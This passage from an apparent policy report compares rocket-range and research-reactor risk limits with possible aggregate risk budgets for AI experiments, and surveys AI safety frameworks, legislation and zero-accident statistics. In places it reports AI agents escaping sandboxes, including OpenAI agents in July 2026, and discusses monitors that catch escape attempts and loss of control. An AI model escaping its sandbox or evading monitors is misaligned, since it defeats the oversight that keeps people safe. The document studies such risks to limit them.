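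Expected casualties don't distinguish a likely small accident from an unlikely large one, so both sets of rules add protection against large accidents. The Range Commanders Council limits the probability of accidents with many casualties, and the permitted probability falls faster than the number of casualties rises. Section 450.101 gives operators a choice of three methods. They can show that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. They can use a system that can end the flight, usually by destroying the rocket or cutting its engines. Or they can show that the vehicle is reliable enough, given the damage a failure could do.

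### How many launches use up a year's allowance

The FAA's rule limits the risk of each launch but sets no annual total. The Range Commanders Council sets limits per mission and per year. Dividing its annual limit by its limit per mission gives the number of missions at maximum risk that would reach the annual limit.

| Group and harm | Limit per mission | Limit per year | Missions at the maximum |
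|---|---|---|---|
| Public, expected casualties | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 30 |
| Public, expected deaths (advisory) | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 33 |
| Mission and neighbouring personnel, expected casualties | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 100 |
| Mission and neighbouring personnel, expected deaths (advisory) | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 33 |

A range that used its whole public allowance every year would cause an average of one casualty about every 333 years. The 2020 supplement derives that allowance from the risk that aircraft pose to people on the ground. Someone living within five miles of one of the 100 busiest American airports had about a 3 in 100 million chance per year of being killed on the ground by a plane crash. Crashes injure or kill about three people on the ground for each death there, so the chance of becoming a casualty is about 1 in 10 million per year. Large launches put about 300,000 people at risk. If each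 of them faced the same risk as people living near those airports, the expected total would be 0.03 casualties per year.

The Range Commanders Council then divided this by ten, because calculated launch risks are much less certain than crash statistics. That gives 0.003 per year, or 0.0001 per mission when spread over 30 missions. The council considered 30 a cautious number because there had recently been closer to 15 launches a year at its two main space launch ranges.

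The derivation supports the rough size of the limit but not the exact figure. According to the supplement, the risk near an airport depends strongly on distance, and the crash data don't clearly separate bystanders from people who accepted the risk. The supplement rounds every limit to the nearest factor of three. The comparison also covers only people near an airport or range, and someone could reasonably ask why a community should accept the risk of a rocket range in addition to that of aircraft.

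Ranges review their activity periodically and should change their policy for accepting missions if the total risk from the missions they accept in an average year exceeds the annual limit. Reaching the limit therefore does not automatically block further launches, and a range could exceed it in a busy year and correct its policy afterwards. The standard is also advisory, and a range commander may waive its limits for an important mission, preferably in writing beforehand. The standard is inconsistent about whether the annual limit is mandatory. In the main text, public risk "should not exceed" the limit, which in this standard means that a range can depart from it without a waiver, but the summary table lists the limit among the mandatory requirements.

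A range may manage risk by the annual total alone if its missions are frequent and each carries about a hundredth of the risk normally allowed per mission. At 0.000001 expected casualties per mission, 3,000 missions would reach the annual limit for the public. The range then doesn't have to analyse thousands of nearly identical small tests one by one, but it must show from past records that they are alike.

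There is no annual limit on individual risk. A person exposed to the maximum risk on 30 missions in a year would have a 3 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty that year. The supplement argues that the same person is unlikely to be exposed to the maximum each time, because winds change, launches take place at different times of day, and people move around. That argument is weaker for someone who lives under a flight path and rarely leaves home.

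The FAA's limit on each launch does not cap the national total. Flying reports that the FAA licensed more than 200 commercial space operations in fiscal year 2025. If 200 operations each used the full 0.0001, they would add up to 0.02 expected casualties across the country without any operator breaking the rule. Most launches probably carry less risk than the limit allows.

The supplement also defines a single mission as running from lift-off until the vehicle reaches orbit or, if it doesn't reach orbit, until the last piece lands. A later return from orbit is a separate mission with its own allowance. Several vehicles launched for one purpose normally share a single allowance, and a range has to justify giving them separate ones. These definitions make it hard to gain extra allowances by splitting one mission into several.

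### Calculating debris risk

Rocket ranges first try to confine each flight to an area they have cleared of people. A rocket without enough energy to leave that area can't hurt the public, however likely it is to fail. When containment is impractical, as it is for most flights to orbit, analysts estimate casualties instead.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) divides the work into separate analyses. Analysts calculate the rocket's planned path and the paths it could take if it malfunctioned, for instance by turning off course. They estimate how likely a failure is at each stage of flight, how the rocket would break up, and where the wind would carry the pieces. They combine these results with a map of where people are and what kinds of buildings would shelter them.

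Suppose that a rocket has a 1% chance of breaking up during one part of its flight. The break-up would produce 100 dangerous fragments, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in a certain town, so on average 0.1 fragments would land there. The town has 10,000 people spread evenly over 10 square kilometres, or one person per 1,000 square metres. If a fragment hurts anyone within an area of 10 square metres, it hurts 0.01 people on average. The expected number of casualties is

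1% × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

a tenth of the limit for the launch. Analysts repeat the calculation for other towns, fragments and moments of flight, and add the results to the risks from toxic gas and blast. As with the union bound, adding can make the total too high but never too low.

The calculation also has to include the system that ends a failing flight. Federal regulations in the eCFR require operators to calculate the risk both when this system works and when it fails. They also forbid operators to set limits that would trigger the system where destroying the rocket would endanger the public more than letting it fly on. For example, if a rocket goes off course over the sea, it may be safer to leave it intact until it has passed a populated coast.

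All of these numbers are uncertain. According to the Range Commanders Council, the 90% confidence bounds on a calculated launch risk can be several orders of magnitude apart. The Council lets a range ignore this uncertainty if the estimate is below a third of the limit, and otherwise requires the range to calculate it. Under a limit of 0.0001, an estimate of 0.00003 would pass without further work, although the true risk might be ten times as high, or three times the limit. Ranges defend the rule by saying that their simple methods usually overestimate risk. If so, most launches that pass are safer than their estimates suggest, but the limit still applies to the estimate, with no stated confidence that the true risk is below 0.0001.

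Section 450.103 requires the operator to compare data from each flight with the assumptions in its safety analysis and resolve any inconsistency before that vehicle flies again. A laboratory would take the same precaution if it reassessed the next run after each result.

### Reactivity limits in research reactors

A research reactor produces neutrons for experiments, and scientists often place samples inside or next to its core. A sample can absorb neutrons, scatter them back into the fuel or, if it contains uranium, release more of them. Each of these effects changes the core's reactivity.

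Reactivity measures how far a nuclear chain reaction is from holding steady. At zero the power stays constant, above zero it rises, and below zero it falls.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses most American research reactors outside the Department of Energy. Each licence includes technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the staff may run the reactor. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-15.1 and the commission's guidance for licence applications, NUREG-1537 (1996), set out what the specifications should contain. Both call for a limit on the reactivity of each experiment and a limit on the total for all experiments. Regulatory Guide 2.2 (1973) explains how to choose these limits.

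The guide recommends limiting the combined reactivity of all unsecured experiments, which are those that might shift because they aren't firmly fastened in place. Their total should not exceed the reactor's limit for one secured experiment or its shutdown margin, whichever is smaller. The shutdown margin is how far below zero the control rods can hold the reactivity. If every unsecured experiment moved at once, the effect would then be no worse than a single failure that the safety analysis already covers.

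The University of Missouri Research Reactor follows this pattern. Its specifications give these limits, as percentages of reactivity:

| Experiment | Limit |
|---|---|
| Each movable experiment | 0.1% |
| Each unsecured experiment | 0.25% |
| Each secured, removable experiment | 0.6% |
| All unsecured experiments together | 0.6% |

The total limit allows two unsecured experiments at the per-experiment maximum, but not three. In a uranium-fuelled reactor, reactivity above roughly 0.7% can make the power multiply within a fraction of a second, too fast for control rods to respond. A sudden change of 0.6% is below that threshold.

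The specifications add up the size of each effect and ignore whether it is positive or negative. Staff therefore cannot count a sample that lowers reactivity by absorbing neutrons as offsetting one that raises it. If they relied on such an offset and the absorber fell out, reactivity would jump. A limit on gross risk similarly ignores expected benefits.

When staff remove a sample, its share of this total becomes available for another, so the reactor can run thousands of experiments one after another without reaching the limit, whereas each experiment would permanently use up part of a risk budget. The rule limits how severe an accident can be at any one moment, but not the chance of an accident over a year. A reactor that changed its samples ten times as often would have more chances to mishandle one. The equivalent for a laboratory would be a cap on how many hazardous agents run at the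 same time, which would limit the size of a cluster of escapes but not the number of clusters.

### Rules that assume an experiment fails

Reactor specifications also limit what an experiment may contain, usually on the assumption that its container has broken. Many university reactors allow at most 25 milligrams of explosive in a sample, and only if calculations or tests show that the container would withstand the explosion. Samples of fissile material produce radioactive iodine and strontium as their atoms split, so the specifications cap how much of these products may build up. The staff calculate the dose to people nearby as if the material had escaped, so they can't justify a larger sample by arguing that the capsule is very unlikely to leak.

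Under Regulatory Guide 2.2, a sample in a single capsule must be small enough that its complete release would give people no more than a tenth of the annual dose limits. The guide permits a larger release for a sample in two capsules, because both would have to fail. This assumes that the capsules fail independently, which would not be true in a fire that melted both.

ANSI/ANS-15.1 and NUREG-1537 also require that the failure of one experiment not cause another to fail or damage the reactor. Without this rule, a sum over the separate experiments would be misleading, because one explosion could knock several samples out of place and change their reactivity at the same time. Reviewers have to consider how each new experiment would affect its neighbours as well as what it contains.

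Under NUREG-1537, the applicant analyses a maximum hypothetical accident for the reactor as a whole. This is a release of radioactive material chosen to be worse than any credible accident. For many small reactors, the applicant assumes that the metal covering of one fuel element fails in air, without the pool water that would normally trap much of the release. For some, the assumed accident is the failure of an experiment containing fissile material. The applicant has to show that the resulting radiation doses would be acceptable, but doesn't have to explain how the accident could start or estimate its probability.

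If the worst possible release is tolerable, nobody needs to estimate its probability, which is the hardest part of a risk estimate. The method works because a small reactor holds a limited amount of radioactive material, and it depends on the applicant choosing an accident worse than any credible one. In February 2021, a badly latched fuel element overheated and partly melted in the research reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in Maryland. The doses to the public were far below the legal limits, as the safety analysis had predicted for damage of this kind. But no experiment had caused the accident, so limits on experiments could not have prevented it.

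### Whether AI experiments could have similar limits

Reactor staff limit a sample's reactivity, which they can measure before running the sample at full power. They put it in the core at low power and see how far they have to move a control rod to keep the chain reaction steady. Range analysts can only estimate casualties in advance, but they can base the estimate on counts of people, the weights of fragments and how often similar rockets have failed.

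AI developers have no comparable measurement of danger. They can add up the computing used across training runs, but the same amount of computing can produce a harmless model or one skilled at hacking. Scores on tests of dangerous abilities measure danger more directly, but as Barnett and Thiergart's example showed, they depend heavily on the software that supports the model. A sum of these scores would be even less informative, because agents can combine their skills.

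A developer can more easily measure the setup of an experiment, including the number of agents running at once, the outside addresses they can reach, the passwords they hold and the safeguards the developer has switched off. Limits on these would resemble the reactor's limits on explosives, since staff could check them before the run without estimating the chance of an escape. They would bound the risk only if somebody had also shown how much harm an agent could do within them. For a reactor, the physics makes it possible to show this in the safety analysis.

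The confidence bounds on a launch's risk can be far apart, but falling debris follows known laws and doesn't adapt to safety measures. An AI agent working on a difficult task may try one route after another until it finds a way out of its sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Its chance of success also depends on abilities that change with every new model. A range has to show that its missions are alike before it relies on their past record, and a laboratory that tests a more capable model each time would often fail to meet that condition.

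The closest AI equivalent to a rocket that can't leave a cleared area is a computer with no connection to any other. A model on such a machine can't attack a distant server, whatever its abilities. Many tests can already use this kind of limit, and where they can, developers should prefer it to an estimate of risk, as rocket ranges prefer containment. Harm is still possible, for example if someone carries the model's output out of the room or later connects the machine. Tests of how an agent behaves on the real internet can't use this limit.

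A launch also ends when the last piece lands, and the operator can then make a final count of the casualties. A model that copies itself out of a test may cause damage in a later year, so an annual limit would need a rule for recording that damage.

Someone also needs the authority to refuse an experiment before it starts. The FAA can refuse a licence, a range commander can cancel a mission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a reactor. These authorities don't review every experiment in equal detail. Under ANSI/ANS-15.1, a local committee reviews new types of reactor experiment, and staff can then approve similar ones more quickly if they stay within the specifications. AI developers, which may run thousands of evaluations in a week, could use the same arrangement, with an outside authority approving the limits and the types of experiment and the laboratory's own staff checking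 each run against them.

A single authority makes consistent rules possible but doesn't guarantee them. SpARC, an industry committee that advises the FAA on launch licensing, calls the agency's procedure for accepting alternative safety methods "entirely opaque". The committee wants the FAA to give written reasons whenever it accepts or rejects an operator's claim that another method is equally safe. An AI regulator would face such claims constantly, because AI has no settled safety methods to compare alternatives with.

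For AI experiments, the developer itself usually decides whether a run may start, and the American guidance of October 2026 leaves that decision with the developer's senior leadership. An outside authority would also have trouble tracking how much of an annual allowance a developer had used. A rocket launch is visible for hundreds of kilometres, and a reactor needs fuel that governments already track, but an evaluation with the safeguards switched off looks like any other computing job from outside the data centre. A regulator could learn about it only from the developer's own records or from inspectors with access to its systems.

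## Limits set by AI developers and regulators

AI developers and governments have adopted many limits since 2023, but most are based on what a model can do or how much computation went into training it. Very few are based on the probability of an accident, which is needed to bound the cumulative risk of a series of experiments.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a stated harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives an example from the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help. A compute threshold is an amount of computation. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have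 stricter duties if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

Of probabilities, capabilities and compute, only probabilities can be added to bound the risk of a series of experiments. A capability threshold does not capture how risk accumulates, because if a developer tests one model 100 times, the model stays on the same side of the threshold while the cumulative chance of an accident rises with every test. Amounts of compute can be added, but the total is a poor measure of danger.

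### Turning a risk threshold into a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung) argues that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability or compute thresholds, which are only proxies for risk. A company that sets its risk threshold in advance will find it harder to decide, after an expensive training run, that whatever risk it now faces is acceptable. The threshold also helps the company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. And it leaves engineers free to choose the safety measures, instead of committing them to particular ones before anyone knows what works.

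The main difficulty is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A fixed limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, which replaces some of the temptation to relax the limit. Choosing the limit involves value judgements, such as how much safety measures may cost, and Koessler and her co-authors consider regulators the most legitimate people to make these judgements.

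They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mostly indirectly. The company chooses a risk threshold, maps the steps by which an AI system could cause the harm, works out the capability at which the risk would become too high, and tests its models for that capability. Even here, the risk threshold should inform the decision without settling it. Compute serves only as an early filter to pick out models that need closer attention.

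The indirect method can allow too much total risk if a laboratory runs more tests than it assumed. Suppose a laboratory accepts a 0.1% chance per year of a sandbox escape and expects to run ten hazardous tests a year, so it allows each test 0.01%. It calculates that a test stays within this allowance if the model can't solve a certain set of hacking tasks, and it adopts those tasks as its capability threshold. Two years later, it runs 200 hazardous tests a year with models just below the threshold. Every test complies, but the total risk may be 2% a year, twenty times what the laboratory meant to accept. A laboratory that uses this method should record how many tests it assumed and recalculate the threshold when the number changes.

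### A risk tolerance per year

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They would eventually express this aggregate limit as probability multiplied by severity, per unit of time. Until severity is easier to quantify, they would describe a harmful scenario in words and set a numerical limit on its probability, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

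The example illustrates the format, and 10% a year is very loose as a long-term limit. If the years were independent, the chance of at least one such event in a decade would be 65%. Experiments could use only part of the 10%, because the limit also has to cover released models.

Campos and colleagues cite a precedent in American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once per 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane. This is closer to a per-experiment limit than to an aggregate one, because it permits more failures as total flight hours increase. With 10,000 planes in the air at all times, it would permit about one such failure every 11 years, and with 20,000 planes, about two.

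The framework applies a risk tolerance through two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of escape attempts that a monitor stops. When a model reaches the risk indicator's threshold, the developer must meet the matching control indicator threshold or pause development. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third.

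For a series, the calculation must also include the number of experiments. Suppose the tolerance is a 1% chance per year of an undetected escape, and a model at the risk threshold finds a way out of its sandbox in 1% of tests. If the developer runs 100 tests a year, there will be one such attempt on average, so the monitor may miss at most 1% of attempts. With 1,000 tests a year there will be ten, so the monitor may miss at most 0.1%, even though the model and the tolerance are the same.

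Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run. Even without the finished model, developers can set the tolerance, choose the indicators and predict which safeguards they will need. During training, they would mainly have to measure the indicators and look for dangers they had missed.

### Limits in company frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Many then published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve of these frameworks and lists capability thresholds among their shared features. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, still begins by identifying dangerous capability levels.

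Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from Campos and colleagues. One researcher scored the criteria on governance and another the rest, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two more researchers checked the scores for consistency. The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

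Companies scored especially low on setting a risk tolerance. Meta received 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine companies were below 10%. Several frameworks described unacceptable harms. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But no company combined a severity with a probability, so none had a limit that anyone could divide among experiments. The companies also didn't document how they would choose such a limit.

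These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The grading also involved judgement, and the graders work at SaferAI, which proposed the benchmark and helped G42, one of the graded companies, write its framework. The absence of probability limits is easier to check than the percentages, because anyone can search a public document for a number.

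The Future of Life Institute's later assessment of company practice, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, but ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment for its broader set of evaluations and its use of outside testers. More testing gives a company better evidence about its models, but outsiders still can't tell how much risk the company would accept.

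### Testing at fixed steps

Developers have also tried to limit how much a model can improve between tests. They measure improvement by effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with half the computation, each operation counts twice.

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. Its sixfold safety buffer meant that tests should give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that passed could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. This margin had to cover other errors, such as evaluators failing to bring out the model's full ability. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective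 compute had more than doubled.

Shorter intervals between tests make it less likely that a dangerous ability will appear unnoticed, but they require more tests. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, with a final test at the end, a developer runs four tests if it tests at every fourfold increase and seven if it tests at every doubling. Each test of a partly trained model is an experiment with its own risk, especially if the evaluators give the model tools. Neither policy limited the number of steps or gave a probability for an accident during one of them.

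The method also assumes that abilities grow fairly steadily with effective compute. But better supporting software can raise a model's abilities without further training, as Barnett and Thiergart's GPT-4 Turbo example showed. A buffer defined in training compute may not cover such an improvement.

Anthropic kept the fourfold interval in version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Stelling and colleagues gave this version full marks for test frequency because it was the only policy to specify both a time interval and an increase in compute. Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold, while seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a rewrite based on risk reports and safety roadmaps.

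OpenAI now has two frameworks, its Preparedness Framework and the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties. The newer framework requires a set of evaluations before deployment and allows assessments at other times, including during development. It gives no compute interval between assessments in its account of risk assessment.

### A slowly rising compute ceiling

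Governments could limit the size of steps for all developers at once by capping the computation in a training run and raising the cap gradually. One proposal aimed at accidents during training would require independent inspectors for runs above one threshold and special permission for runs above a higher one.

The inspectors would work for a government or an international body and have no past or present conflict of interest with the developer. They would test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points, using a fixed share of the run's computing budget. They could pause the run at any time, and the developer could appeal. An exception to the higher threshold would need a supermajority on an international board of experts and the agreement of every country's representative.

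Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, for example by 0.2%, which would double them in just under a year. The gradual rise avoids the sudden jump that might follow a fixed pause, when many developers could start much larger runs at once. The board could also vote to lower the thresholds quickly if someone discovered how to train equally capable models with less computation, although a developer might keep the discovery secret.

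A training run that uses little computation can produce a very capable model if it starts from a model that took a lot of computation to train. The proposal therefore counts all the computation in a model's history, going back to before September 2021. This includes the full histories of the model it started from and of any models that generated its training data. The total also gives less weight to less precise arithmetic. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts as 0.7 of a standard operation, and multiplying two 64-bit numbers as 1.33.

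Suppose a developer starts from a model trained with 10²⁶ standard operations and trains it further with 10²⁴. The new training data came from another model with a separate total of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The finished model counts as 1.51 × 10²⁶. If the ceiling is 1.5 × 10²⁶, the developer needs special permission even for this small addition. Splitting a long run into ten short ones doesn't avoid the ceiling, because each run's total includes the computation of those before it.

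This accounting requires records that developers may not have. A developer doesn't have to trace anything if it starts from random weights and uses only data that it can prove existed before September 2021. Newer web pages are harder to account for because some of their text came from AI models with unknown histories.

The ceiling applies to each model's history and doesn't limit the risk of the series, since a hundred developers could each complete a run just below it. The rule would help indirectly, because each new model would go only slightly beyond models already tested, making the earlier tests better evidence about it. For models below the lower threshold, the proposal suggests that evaluation can wait until after training if their outputs haven't reached people or vulnerable computers. Training that lets a model use tools on connected systems wouldn't meet that condition.

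A waiting period would limit steps by time instead of compute. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in November 2026 that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If every generation had to wait, a developer could produce at most about four to six generations a year this way, but it could still run any number of experiments within each one. Some safety experts told Common Dreams that Amodei's proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances.

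### What laws require during training and internal testing

The laws in the EU, California and New York rely largely on frameworks that developers write themselves. A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the accompanying Code of Practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria for risk management. Each company defines the level of risk it considers acceptable, and the code contains no numerical limit on the probability of an accident, per experiment or in aggregate.

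California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation, especially if the developer has promised only to keep risk "acceptable". The law defines a catastrophe by the number of people hurt or the amount of damage, but it doesn't limit the probability of one, either per experiment or in aggregate. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and also lacks both limits.

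OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the European and Californian requirements. It covers, among other risks, the risk of a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". If ten separate escapes during a series of experiments each caused $200 million in losses, the total would be $2 billion, but none of the escapes would reach the threshold.

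The framework covers model development as well as release, but it applies to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that result from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI assigns models to tiers by capability and approves continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. It says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and from loss of control. But its rules for accepting risk set no maximum probability of harm for a single experiment or a series. OpenAI's separate guidelines for training safety cases address training runs more directly.

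*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for American federal oversight, would give the government more control over how models are classified. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI within six months and specify the safeguards each level requires, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review the safeguards during development.

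This system, like the reactor rules that assume a broken container, would not depend on an estimate of the chance of an accident. But a model's hazard level would be the same whether a company tested it once or a thousand times. The proposal sets no numerical limit, either per experiment or in aggregate. If someone later set an aggregate limit, the proposal's examiners would be well placed to count a company's experiments.

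The voluntary American practices of October 2026 deal more directly with training and evaluation. According to National Law Review, they recommend that developers assess risk before each run and use computing infrastructure once before discarding it. This would reduce the chance that a password or program left by one run is available in the next. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

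Several bills in Congress would add legal powers, mostly over individual models rather than total risk. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a model is released.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not cover experiments at all. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems that cost more than $100 million to train. But it applies to systems that companies offer to others, and its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". Two congressmen introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face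 breach. That breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so both provisions might exclude it.

Some proposals from November 2026 would regulate more of the training process. California's governor published recommendations for independent testing at all stages of training and for giving the state power to cap the use of AI to design its successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Australia plans to require security controls during development, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet specified which companies and models the rules will cover. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the definition of acceptable risks and controls on training among the gaps in regulation.

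### Risk relative to competitors

Some company frameworks allow a developer to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found at least implicit references to this idea in six of thirteen frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. These frameworks use marginal risk, which is the difference a model makes to existing risk.

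If a criminal can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company may prevent little harm by refusing the same request. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic argued that it would add little risk in such a case, and said it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets stricter conditions. To loosen its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the competitor's position, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Strict safeguards also take time and cost money, although the frameworks don't give this as a reason for loosening them.

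Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could know enough about a competitor's model to make this judgement, because companies struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities and safeguards. The criminal also may not know which model is easiest to misuse, or may gain more from two models together than from either alone.

Their other objection is that small increases accumulate. Suppose the risk of some catastrophe is 1% a year and ten companies in turn each make a decision that raises the current risk by a tenth. No decision adds more than a quarter of a percentage point, but the final risk is 2.6%. Each company measures its increase against a baseline that the previous companies have already raised. The total increase is easy to miss unless a regulator or another body tracks it. A company could also track its own increases by measuring every change from one fixed date, such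 as the start of the year.

The developers' argument is much weaker for accidents during experiments than for misuse. A criminal with access to one dangerous model may have little use for another, but an agent's escape from one laboratory doesn't make a second escape from another laboratory any less harmful. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control. A second such model could double the risk, and the two might be more dangerous still if they interacted. If several laboratories shared a risk budget, careless experiments at one would use up more of it, and the others would have to be more careful to keep the total within the limit.

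## Estimating risk from a record without accidents

To divide an aggregate risk limit among experiments, a laboratory has to estimate the risk of each one. Its evidence will most likely be a clean record, meaning past experiments in which the harm in question never occurred. A clean record can rule out high risks, and a longer one can rule out lower risks as well, but neither can show that the risk is zero.

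### The rule of three

The earlier example, in which 300 clean runs supported a 1% bound, follows a general rule. If independent runs all have the same unknown chance p of an accident, the 95% upper bound on p after n clean runs is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, *n* runs without an accident give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n* on the risk per run. After 3,000 clean runs, for example, the bound is about 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number of clean runs needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 as 29,956. Higher confidence takes more runs, because the 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%. With one accident in the record, the 3 becomes about 4.7 at 95% confidence, and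 the laboratory needs about 47,000 runs in total for a bound of 1 in 10,000.

The rule bounds the risk of a single run, and the union bound extends it to a series. For example, 30,000 clean runs support a limit of 1% on the combined risk of the next 100 runs. To claim a 1% limit for its next series this way, a laboratory needs a clean record 300 times as long as the series.

The runs used to build an accident-free record carry risk themselves. If the true chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 per run, a laboratory that sets out to complete 30,000 runs has a 95% chance of causing at least one accident. If the true chance is ten times lower, it still has a 26% chance. For a serious harm, collecting the evidence would use far more of the risk budget than the series of experiments it was meant to justify. The laboratory can avoid this by counting a harmless substitute event, such as an escape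 from an inner sandbox into a second barrier around it. This bounds only the probability of the substitute event, so the laboratory also needs a separate argument about how often that event would lead to the real harm.

### Predicting the next series

A laboratory may care more about the chance that its next series will run without an accident than about a bound on p. Bayesian statistics can estimate this chance, but it needs a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p before any runs take place. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

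After n clean runs, each value of p gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, because high values make a clean record less likely. If p were known, the next m runs would all be clean with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. Averaging this over the weights gives

∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For a 99% chance that the next 100 runs are clean, the laboratory needs about 9,900 clean runs already. With 300, it can be 99% sure of only the next three. If the next series is as long as the record, the chance that it will be clean is only about one half.

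The prediction needs 9,900 runs, compared with 30,000 for the rule of three, because it averages over all values of p, including very low ones, while the rule of three uses only the highest value that the record hasn't ruled out. But the prediction depends on the prior.

A uniform prior can make the prediction far too optimistic because it spreads belief evenly within every range of values, an assumption nobody has evidence for. The prior looks cautious because few engineers would consider their own sandbox as unsafe as it implies. Before the first run, it gives a 50% chance that the run will cause an accident, and only a 1 in 10,000 chance that p is below 1 in 10,000.

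### Why testing alone can't establish very low risks

In 1993, the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that some systems need to be so reliable that no feasible amount of testing could show that they are. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the argument to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers had about a 1 in 92 million chance of a fatal accident per mile. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, a company would have to drive it 275 million miles without a fatality, or 27.5 billion miles to show that it is a hundred times safer. When the paper appeared, Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles.

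Aviation's standard for catastrophic failures is at most one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or 34 years of continuous flying by 10,000 planes. An AI laboratory that ran 1,000 hazardous tests a week would need nearly 58 years without an accident to establish a bound of 1 in a million per test, which is longer than any model stays in use.

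Running more tests in parallel would shorten the wait. But the runs would have to be varied enough to count as separate evidence, and each would add its own risk.

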